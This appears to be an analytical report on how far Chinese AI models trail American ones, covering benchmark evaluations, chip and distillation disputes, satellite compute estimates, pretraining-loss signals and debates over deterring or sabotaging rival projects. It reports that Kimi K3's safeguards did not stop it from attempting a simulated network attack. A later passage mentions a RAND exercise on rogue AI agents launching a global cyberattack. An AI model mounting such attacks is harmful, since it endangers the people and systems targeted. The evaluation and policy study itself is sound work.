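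A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and its chances rise towards 100% the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI estimated both by finding the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 61% of the time. But on an easy task that V4 solves 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.9% of the time, so a benchmark made up of easy tasks can hide a large gap in ability.

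### Which tests should count?

CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points, which is small compared with the 460-point gap between them. The choice of tasks matters much more. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks.

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
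| Repairing real software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Hacking exercises | 32 | 46 | 71 |

In the first three rows alone, V4 appears to have nearly caught up. DeepSeek's report did not include the last three, which account for most of the difference between its assessment and CAISI's.

CAISI's weighting of tasks is also open to criticism. It gave five fields equal weight, but tested two of them, abstract reasoning and hacking, with one benchmark each. Each of those benchmarks counted as much as three mathematics contests combined, and V4 did badly on both. Giving those two fields less weight would have produced a shorter lag. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick them to make V4 look weak, but its weights may still be wrong for judging how dangerous a rival is. The method also gives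 each model a single ability score, which poorly describes a model that equals GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind it at hacking.

A second objection is that CAISI wrote the program-rewriting test itself and has not published the tasks, so DeepSeek cannot check whether they are fair. But published tasks can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune its model to them. Secrecy also cannot explain the whole gap, because V4's lowest score in the table was on hacking exercises from a public platform. And CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science questions, so it probably set the model up properly.

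### Other measures of the lag

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested V4 only on hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 matched a model five months older on a set of 70 short tasks. On a long simulated attack against a company network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it came out. That makes five estimates for one model that anyone can download:

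| Basis of the estimate | V4's lag |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's benchmarks, as CAISI reads them | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement about reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | About 8 months |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different skills. Estimates for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, differ for the same reason. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that its overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability that of one released four months earlier. UK AISI also found a four-month lag on its short hacking tasks, so the two institutes agreed when they measured the same skill. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability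 was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored 42% on CAISI's secret program-rewriting test, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6. By then CAISI had dropped the abstract puzzles from its published results, so its overall figures for V4 and GLM-5.2 are not strictly comparable.

UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4, which lagged by longer on the simulated attack. The institute thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tried hard to get the best out of them. It also warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April.

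A shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If V4 was equal to GPT-5, the best American score rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At twice that rate, the same 460 points would have been a lag of only four months. A government needs to know the gap in ability to judge whether a rival's weapons could defeat its own, and the lag in months to judge how long it has to prepare its defences.

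### Kimi K3 and the lead that was gone

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot charged much less for it than American companies charged for their best models, and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

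The claim relied heavily on rankings from Arena, a company that asks people to compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which creates the part of a website or app that users see. K3 also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking. But Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that K3 "still trails" Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 overall.

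Axios also contrasted K3's rankings with CAISI's finding that V4 lagged by eight months, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Part of the change came from K3 being a better model than V4. On an index of nine tests by the company Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 57 and V4 Pro 44, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. But the rest of the apparent collapse may have come from a change in the kind of test. Arena measures which answers people like, and several models can handle many everyday requests well, whereas CAISI's tests include tasks that most models fail.

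A week after K3's launch, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack lets an intruder run any code on the target. K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the strongest American models achieved it for 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

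K3 was still capable enough to be dangerous. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two most reliable American models had completed it six and seven times out of ten. But ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in about 15% of such ten-attempt tests. The browser-flaw result is more certain. K3 succeeded at none of the 41 tasks, which suggests a true rate no higher than about 7% even allowing for chance, compared with nearly 50% for the American models.

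The institutes called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, and they based its overall hacking score on the browser test alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The American models also ran without the outer safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. Testing them this way was reasonable for comparing what the two countries' developers can build, but it exaggerates the American advantage for ordinary users, who cannot switch those safeguards off.

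Other estimates also put K3 behind, though not by much. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that K3 could solve some tasks in a set where no publicly tested model had solved any by the end of 2025. American models first solved some of them in early 2026, so K3 was perhaps half a year behind on that measure. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess, and thought that K3's benchmark scores overstated its abilities. Clark (2026), who works for Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks.

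So the headline was defensible for front-end coding but wrong for hacking, and Moonshot itself contradicted it on overall performance. The disagreement continued after the tests. At a Harvard forum in October, former National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan put the American lead at about six months. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

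### Chips in Thailand

Even a perfect test of K3 would not show how Moonshot built it. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of obtaining Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying. He said Moonshot had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). According to Tom's Hardware's report on the launch, Moonshot's own disclosures pointed to the weaker Nvidia chips made for export and to chips from another supplier it did not name.

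Kratsios said only "likely", so the chips in Thailand may not have trained K3. If he was right, Moonshot had a reason to keep quiet, since admitting it would have risked prosecution and tighter controls. But an innocent company would have said much the same about its hardware, so Moonshot's account is weak evidence either way.

Hidden chips can badly distort estimates of a country's computing power. Sullivan told the Harvard audience that China makes only about 4% as many AI chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to chips abroad raise its effective share to nearly 40%. By his figures, an analyst who counted only Chinese-made chips would underestimate China's computing power about tenfold.

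### Answers from Claude

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Fable 5, to train K3. He said Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to do this on a large scale (Quartz, 2026). Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), adds that K3 often calls itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, and writes much like Fable. These traits are suggestive but weak evidence of distillation, because a model can also pick them up from the large amount of text by Claude on the web. DeepSeek said V3 had picked up answers by OpenAI's models this way.

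Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also complained about the lack of evidence. Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. Distillation could still have played a smaller role, because a developer can add another model's answers late in training, and Moonshot could have used older American models for longer. Axios also reports that Fable first appeared in June, which would have given Moonshot a few more weeks.

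On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked any evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Fortune (2026) provides some support for the second claim, reporting that the American company Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data for its own model, Inkling. The spokesperson was answering a question about distillation and did not mention the chips in Thailand.

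The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect many good examples of coding and very few of hacking. K3's results fit this pattern, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking, and the joint test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

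How K3 got its ability matters for judging what China might do next. If it came from hidden chips, China has more computing power than outsiders thought and could use it for something new. If K3 relied on answers from American models, Moonshot may be able to follow American companies but not overtake them, and it would fall further behind if they cut off its access. If Moonshot mainly had better methods, neither chip controls nor stricter filters would slow it much. A government deciding whether to sabotage a Chinese project would care a great deal which explanation was true, but all three are compatible with the same test scores.

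### Why boasts and silence prove little

AI developers have strong commercial reasons to appear ahead of their competitors. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Z.ai went public in January at about $7 billion, was worth about $65 billion by mid-July, and planned a second share listing. When Moonshot released K3, Z.ai's shares fell by almost 30%, according to Fortune (2026).

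It is hard to lie outright about a model that anyone can download and test, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both admitted that they trailed the best American models. Developers can more easily exaggerate by choosing favourable tests or overstating the importance of a small difference. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a smaller DeepSeek model had surpassed Anthropic's Opus 5 on a software benchmark, by 74.2% to 74.0%. The margin of error on CAISI's software tests is usually at least two percentage points, so a lead of 0.2 points is best treated as a tie.

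Americans who judge these models also have a stake in the results. A company that competes with Moonshot may want to play down K3's abilities, or to exaggerate the Chinese threat to get tighter chip controls. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which administers those controls. The British institute's results are a useful check on CAISI's, though the two bodies work closely together.

A state that fears sabotage or tighter controls may instead want its AI to look weaker than it is. Yet while Washington was threatening sanctions, the Chinese spokesperson boasted that some Chinese models already had "world-leading capabilities". The boast helped to rebut the charge of copying. Boasts can also be meant to deter an enemy, as Khrushchev's were when he had only a handful of missiles.

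Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that China has a secret and dangerous AI system. The analyst expects China to keep quiet 95% of the time if it has one and 80% of the time if it does not. Silence then raises the probability only to about 6%, while a boast lowers it to about 1%, because the analyst thinks China is four times as likely to boast if it has no such system. If the analyst instead thought that a state with a dangerous system would show it off to deter an attack, the same boast would be alarming. What the analyst can infer from a statement by Beijing therefore depends on why the analyst thinks Beijing would make it.

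Open weights reduce this dependence on motive, since testers can find out what V4 or K3 can do without trusting anyone's account. But testers can do this only for released models. If a Chinese developer kept its best model to itself, the lags that CAISI and UK AISI have measured would not reflect it.

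## What outsiders can and cannot see of an approaching capability jump

A state that waits until a rival releases a dangerous model may be too late to stop it. To judge a project earlier, it has to rely on indicators, which are observable signs, such as power use or chip purchases, that it treats as evidence of something hidden. Above all, it wants to foresee a capability jump, a gain in AI ability that is much faster than the previous trend and large enough to change the balance between states. Two publications from November 2026 show how much outsiders can learn from indicators. Researchers used satellite pictures to estimate the computing power of a large Chinese data centre to within roughly a factor of two. OpenAI published figures that let outsiders calculate, for the first time, that one measure of its progress had been improving about seven times faster since early that year.

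### Measuring a data centre from orbit

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data-centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's computing power in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power its chips can draw. They bought high-resolution satellite images, counted the cooling units, and used the units' types and sizes to work out how much heat each building could shed.

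The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The researchers saw so few cooling towers in the north zone that they ruled out powerful AI chips there. Four finished buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

A finished building may still be empty, so Epoch AI also looked for signs of activity. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured ghost images of the fans showed that the blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also lists parked cars as a sign that one building was in use. By August 2026, three of the four buildings were running. Epoch AI assumed that about 76% of their capacity was in use, the figure reported for the area, and estimated their power use at 170 megawatts.

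Estimating the number of chips from the power took more guesswork. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier, which gave about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, so the 910Cs equal about 80,000 H100s, and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

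Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity, so it is far behind even at the top of the range. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, which is plausible for one of China's largest sites. But they had already used the same sales estimates to infer which chips were in the buildings, so the check is only partly independent.

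Outsiders can also see new buildings long before they start operating. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Another was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI does not expect it to operate until early 2028.

### What the buildings do not show

Satellite images do not show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 50% more than Horinger, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. An analyst worried about ByteDance would not know whether to include them in the company's total.

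Pictures of China also don't show the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, which agrees with the 4% that Jake Sullivan gave for China's share of chip production. But Chinese companies also rent computing power from foreign data centres. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the rented amount at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

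Outsiders also cannot see what a site is used for. Huawei's documents describe servers at Horinger suited both to training large models and to running them for customers, and the cooling towers look the same for either use.

The largest uncertainty is how well a developer uses its chips. Suppose a state has 14 times less computing power than its rival and wants to match the rival's present models by improving its methods alone. If its algorithmic efficiency rises g-fold each year, closing a G-fold gap takes

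ln G / ln g years.

The table applies this to Horinger and Colossus 2, using the central estimate and both ends of the error range. The growth rates are illustrative.

| Gap in computing power | Months to close it if efficiency triples yearly | Months to close it if efficiency rises thirtyfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 23 | 7 |
| 14-fold | 29 | 9 |
| 31-fold | 38 | 12 |

Error in the satellite estimate shifts the projected timing of the jump by some months, but uncertainty about the rate of improvement shifts it by almost two years. Outsiders cannot see that rate in satellite images. DeepSeek's training of V3 on relatively few chips had already shown how badly a chip count can mislead.

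This simplified calculation assumes that the leader stands still and that a better method helps a small site as much as a large one. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one improvement multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If the benefit rises evenly between those sizes, a developer with 14 times less computing power would get about a threefold gain where the leader got a fourfold one. That would slow the smaller developer, but not enough to make chip counts reliable.

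Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient vary. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than double each year. Dario Amodei's estimate of falling training costs implied about a fourfold gain each year. A company may also have secret methods that work better on large runs. The data gains that Patel and Han found would be hard to detect by satellite, because a better dataset needs no new buildings.

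### A change of pace that outsiders saw late

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers measure its success by the loss, which is the average of

−ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

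Companies usually keep their models' loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published them for the company's main models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training. He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

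Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the 13 figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The analysis left out an unreleased OpenAI model, which outsiders could not have tested.

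Outsiders could therefore measure the change only about nine months after it began. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) objects that public information largely explains the change. Many people knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. This explains the change well, and an attentive analyst could have expected some improvement. But the analyst could not have learned from Brockman's remark how large the improvement was or how long it would last.

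According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old pace, but about five months at the new pace. An analyst who knew OpenAI's current loss but not how fast it was falling would have thought there was plenty of time.

### Which indicator is right?

The loss figures may exaggerate the change. OpenAI used a small test set, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into fragments after GPT-4, which can affect the scores. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR found no matching break in the trends of two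 AI capability indices. To explain the difference, METR hypothesised that models vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Much progress also does not show up in loss. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI introduced its reasoning models in that time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that does not affect the loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall.

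An analyst who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and one who watched only test results would have missed the change in pretraining in 2026. Test results can also conflict. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found acceleration in three of them. The fourth gave models no outside tools and only five attempts at writing working code, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

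Even with a complete record of a model's loss, a government would not know which capabilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### What the developers themselves do not know

A spy inside an AI company could learn its loss figures and find out about its unreleased models, but would also find that the company was unsure what its evidence meant. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR confidential access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that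 METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders had less to go on than METR did.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason. A model that fails at a task when it reasons briefly may succeed when given far more computing power to reason with, so a failed test does not prove that the model can't do the task.

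Some dangerous work might leave almost no outward sign. Pruet and colleagues warn that a rival may find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small data centre. They list codebreaking among the fields in which a discovery could upset the military balance. A new way to break codes would need no factory or test range for outsiders to watch, whereas American analysts in the 1950s could at least count Soviet missile tests. Pruet and colleagues also think the same AI systems might make other secrets easier to uncover, because the systems could work out protected technical information without stealing documents.

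### Can a rival see enough for MAIM to work?

Jason Ross Arnold argued in August 2025, well before OpenAI published its figures, that states could not observe one another's AI projects well enough for MAIM. In his essay for AI Frontiers he describes four problems:

- States would watch computing power, chips and data centres, although better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much.
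- A breakthrough could come faster than a rival could detect it and respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, would be working towards superintelligence at once, which would stretch any intelligence service.
- Spying could itself cause escalation, since a state that looks for signs of danger can also steal what it finds.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence, not MAIM, creates these dangers, and that without agreed steps of escalation and some means of verification, frightened states would attack when they saw fit. They also think rivals can see a good deal. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to obtain their information, and improving it would take time and slow a company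 down.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years to pass between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They suggest that if this proved too little time to respond, states could agree on earlier warning lines with wider safety margins. On the risk of provocation, they note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and need no new doctrine to do so. They think a rival that responded to mild sabotage by fortifying its project and refusing to talk would also reveal its intentions.

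The evidence of November 2026 favours Arnold on the choice of indicators. Anyone with money for satellite images could estimate Horinger's computing power, but the change in OpenAI's pretraining was invisible from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about lax security is a serious answer, since 13 loss figures would fit on a scrap of paper. But it applies better to Chinese spying on American laboratories than to the reverse. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate, because the state controls society more tightly and works closely with its leading companies. China's open-weight models give outsiders some of the missing information, but only after their release.

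Whether a capability jump would happen too fast for outsiders to notice depends on their sources. Several months would be enough for an intelligence service with a well-placed source to notice fully automated research and check what it had heard. But analysts who relied on published information could miss the entire process, since it took nine months for the public to learn about OpenAI's loss figures. The projected months or years are also uncertain, because nobody has yet seen AI research run for long without people.

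Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument about dispersed development, at least for now. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or exceed Horinger. A state can watch a few dozen enormous buildings, but it is much harder to find out which company is using each one, or what a company is doing on rented chips abroad. Arnold's worry therefore applies more to the users than to the buildings.

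Arnold is more convincing about espionage. States already spy on one another, but MAIM makes an intrusion more alarming. A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to read its loss figures, steal its model or prepare to sabotage its next training run. If the rival has announced that it is ready to carry out sabotage, the company has good reason to assume that the intruder is preparing for it.

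The proposal to treat fortification as evidence of hostile intent also needs care. A company has ordinary reasons to protect a valuable model from criminals and competitors, and a state whose project has just been sabotaged would protect it whatever its plans were. Hendrycks and Khoja would wait for other signs, such as a refusal to negotiate. But such signs can also be misread, as when American analysts in 2002 took Iraq's apparent evasions as proof of weapons it did not have.

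### Gradual and abrupt progress

The danger of these blind spots depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues compare two extreme cases, one in which capabilities rise gradually as developers use more resources, and one in which they rise abruptly, so that even a small lead could bring a decisive advantage. A country that trails in AI can attack the leader's project or wait. Attacking leaves it worse off than waiting if progress is gradual, but if progress is abrupt, waiting may bring a worse loss than the war would, which gives the country a stronger reason to strike. Pruet and colleagues add that a state's belief that it has time to respond can itself be stabilising.

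The strike threshold is lower for a large jump than for a small advance. Suppose, as before, that a strike would set the weaker state back 20 and succeed half the time. If the rival's jump would mean a loss of 200, the threshold is 20%. If the rival's next advance would mean a loss of only 20, the threshold is 200%, so the weaker state should not attack even if it is certain the advance is coming. Gradual progress is still dangerous, since ten small losses could add up to the same 200 without any one of them justifying a strike. But the weaker state would see some of those losses as they happened, and could use the time to build defences or catch up.

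Abrupt progress also makes it more dangerous to wait for better evidence. Take the state from the report's first example that has received an alarm and puts the danger at 30%. With a possible loss of 200, striking at once costs it 20 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 200 = 50 on average, while never striking costs it 60. Now suppose that another month of investigation would settle whether the project was dangerous. If f is the chance that a dangerous project makes its jump during that month, waiting and then deciding costs

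0.3 × [200f + 120(1 − f)] = 36 + 24f.

The 120 is the average loss from striking a dangerous project. If the jump were equally likely to come in any month of the next year, f would be 1/12 and the loss from waiting would be 38, so the state should investigate first. Waiting becomes the worse choice only if f exceeds about 58%. That threshold would be lower in practice, because real investigations seldom settle a question completely. The state could therefore decide to strike at once after a report that the jump was only weeks away, even if it still thought there was a 70% chance that the project was harmless.

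Striking is also more dangerous. An attack has to come before the jump to be useful, but at that stage a dangerous project may still look like an ordinary commercial one, so mistakes are more likely. A late attack would meet a stronger opponent. If the jump raised the harm to the attacker from 20 to 60 and cut the chance of success from 50% to 10%, the threshold for striking would rise from 20% to 300%. The state would have its best evidence when it could no longer act on it. Arnold adds that a leader who expects an attack may strike first, so even a state that had chosen to wait would be in danger.

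The record of 2026 does not clearly fit either extreme. OpenAI's loss fell faster after February, but it kept falling from model to model instead of dropping all at once, and the broad capability indices stayed on trend. Yet groundbreaking mathematics appeared at a level of loss that had no known significance beforehand. This is closer to a third case that Pruet and colleagues describe, "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily capable in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A rival watching the overall trend could be right that progress was steady and still be surprised by a sudden advance in the one skill that threatened it.

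## How officials and strategists respond to reports of a rival's AGI

No government has publicly said it received a report that a rival was months away from AGI, so RAND has simulated the situation. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, American volunteers play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

### Two Moonshots

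*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one such exercise, Two Moonshots. Participants first received reports from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company passed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and asked the government for direct support. Participants assessed what the news meant for national security, discussed the options their staffs presented, and recommended a course of action to the president.

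Both reports contained a technical claim that participants had to judge for themselves. The intelligence from China was that Beijing had decided to reach AGI within a year, but that decision did not make the goal possible. Officials might be 90% sure of the decision but give the programme only a 10% chance of meeting its deadline, which puts the chance of success within the year at 9%. If a second spy made them 99% sure of the decision, the chance of success would rise only to about 10%. The weakness of the American company's claim was that the company wanted help and stood to gain if officials believed it, but Washington could at least have sent its own experts to test the model.

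Participants wanted the government to improve its understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad, and to agree on a framework for working with AI companies. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American companies, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage.

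According to Predd and colleagues, participants' beliefs on that last point determined how seriously they took options that might help American AI but could "undermine strategic and crisis stability" between the United States and China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Others worried more about AI's danger to humanity, and some of their proposals would have given up part of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

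Much of the disagreement was therefore about L, the loss from letting the rival succeed, although everyone had read the same reports. Better intelligence on the Chinese programme would not have settled this disagreement, because spying could not reveal what AGI would do to the balance of power.

Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. The aggressive response would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those procedures are slow, but some catch mistakes. The outside review that American agencies skipped in 2002 might have done so. If the officials who fear a rival most are also in the greatest hurry, they are likely to act on the evidence that has been checked least.

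### What volunteers can and cannot show

RAND's Girven calls the exercises a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason when technology moves faster than they can follow. The exercises are good at exposing questions that nobody has prepared to answer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another exercise in the series, in which participants responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. A government that blamed the wrong party could therefore choose the wrong response, which is a different mistake from responding too slowly.

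Exercises are much weaker evidence of how often a real government would choose a given option. If none of six groups chose it, the true rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that assumes the volunteers behaved exactly like cabinet members, which they probably do not. RAND recruits people with relevant experience. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions about an AI-generated virus, in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts took part. But people who give up a day to discuss AGI may take it more seriously than the average minister does, and their bad choices in an exercise do not kill anyone.

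The link between first-mover beliefs and risky choices also has more than one explanation. RAND did not assign the beliefs at random, so some participants may have arrived wanting a tough policy towards China and adopted the belief that justified it. Two Moonshots also gave every participant one clear account of the Chinese programme, whereas in August 1960 the American agencies gave Eisenhower three alternative accounts of the Soviet missile programme and could not agree on one.

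### What evidence would justify a strike?

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would change the competition between the United States and China. He does not expect the first country to build AGI to dominate automatically, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail.

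One of his nine recommendations is that the government rehearse a scenario to find out when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI. He also wants better ways to track the inputs to AGI, talks with China about AI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

In the body of the report, Stokes suggests that a "laggard state" could attack the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins (2026), who quotes him in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, takes the laggard to be the United States. But Stokes considers each stage of the race for both countries, so China would have the same option if the United States were ahead.

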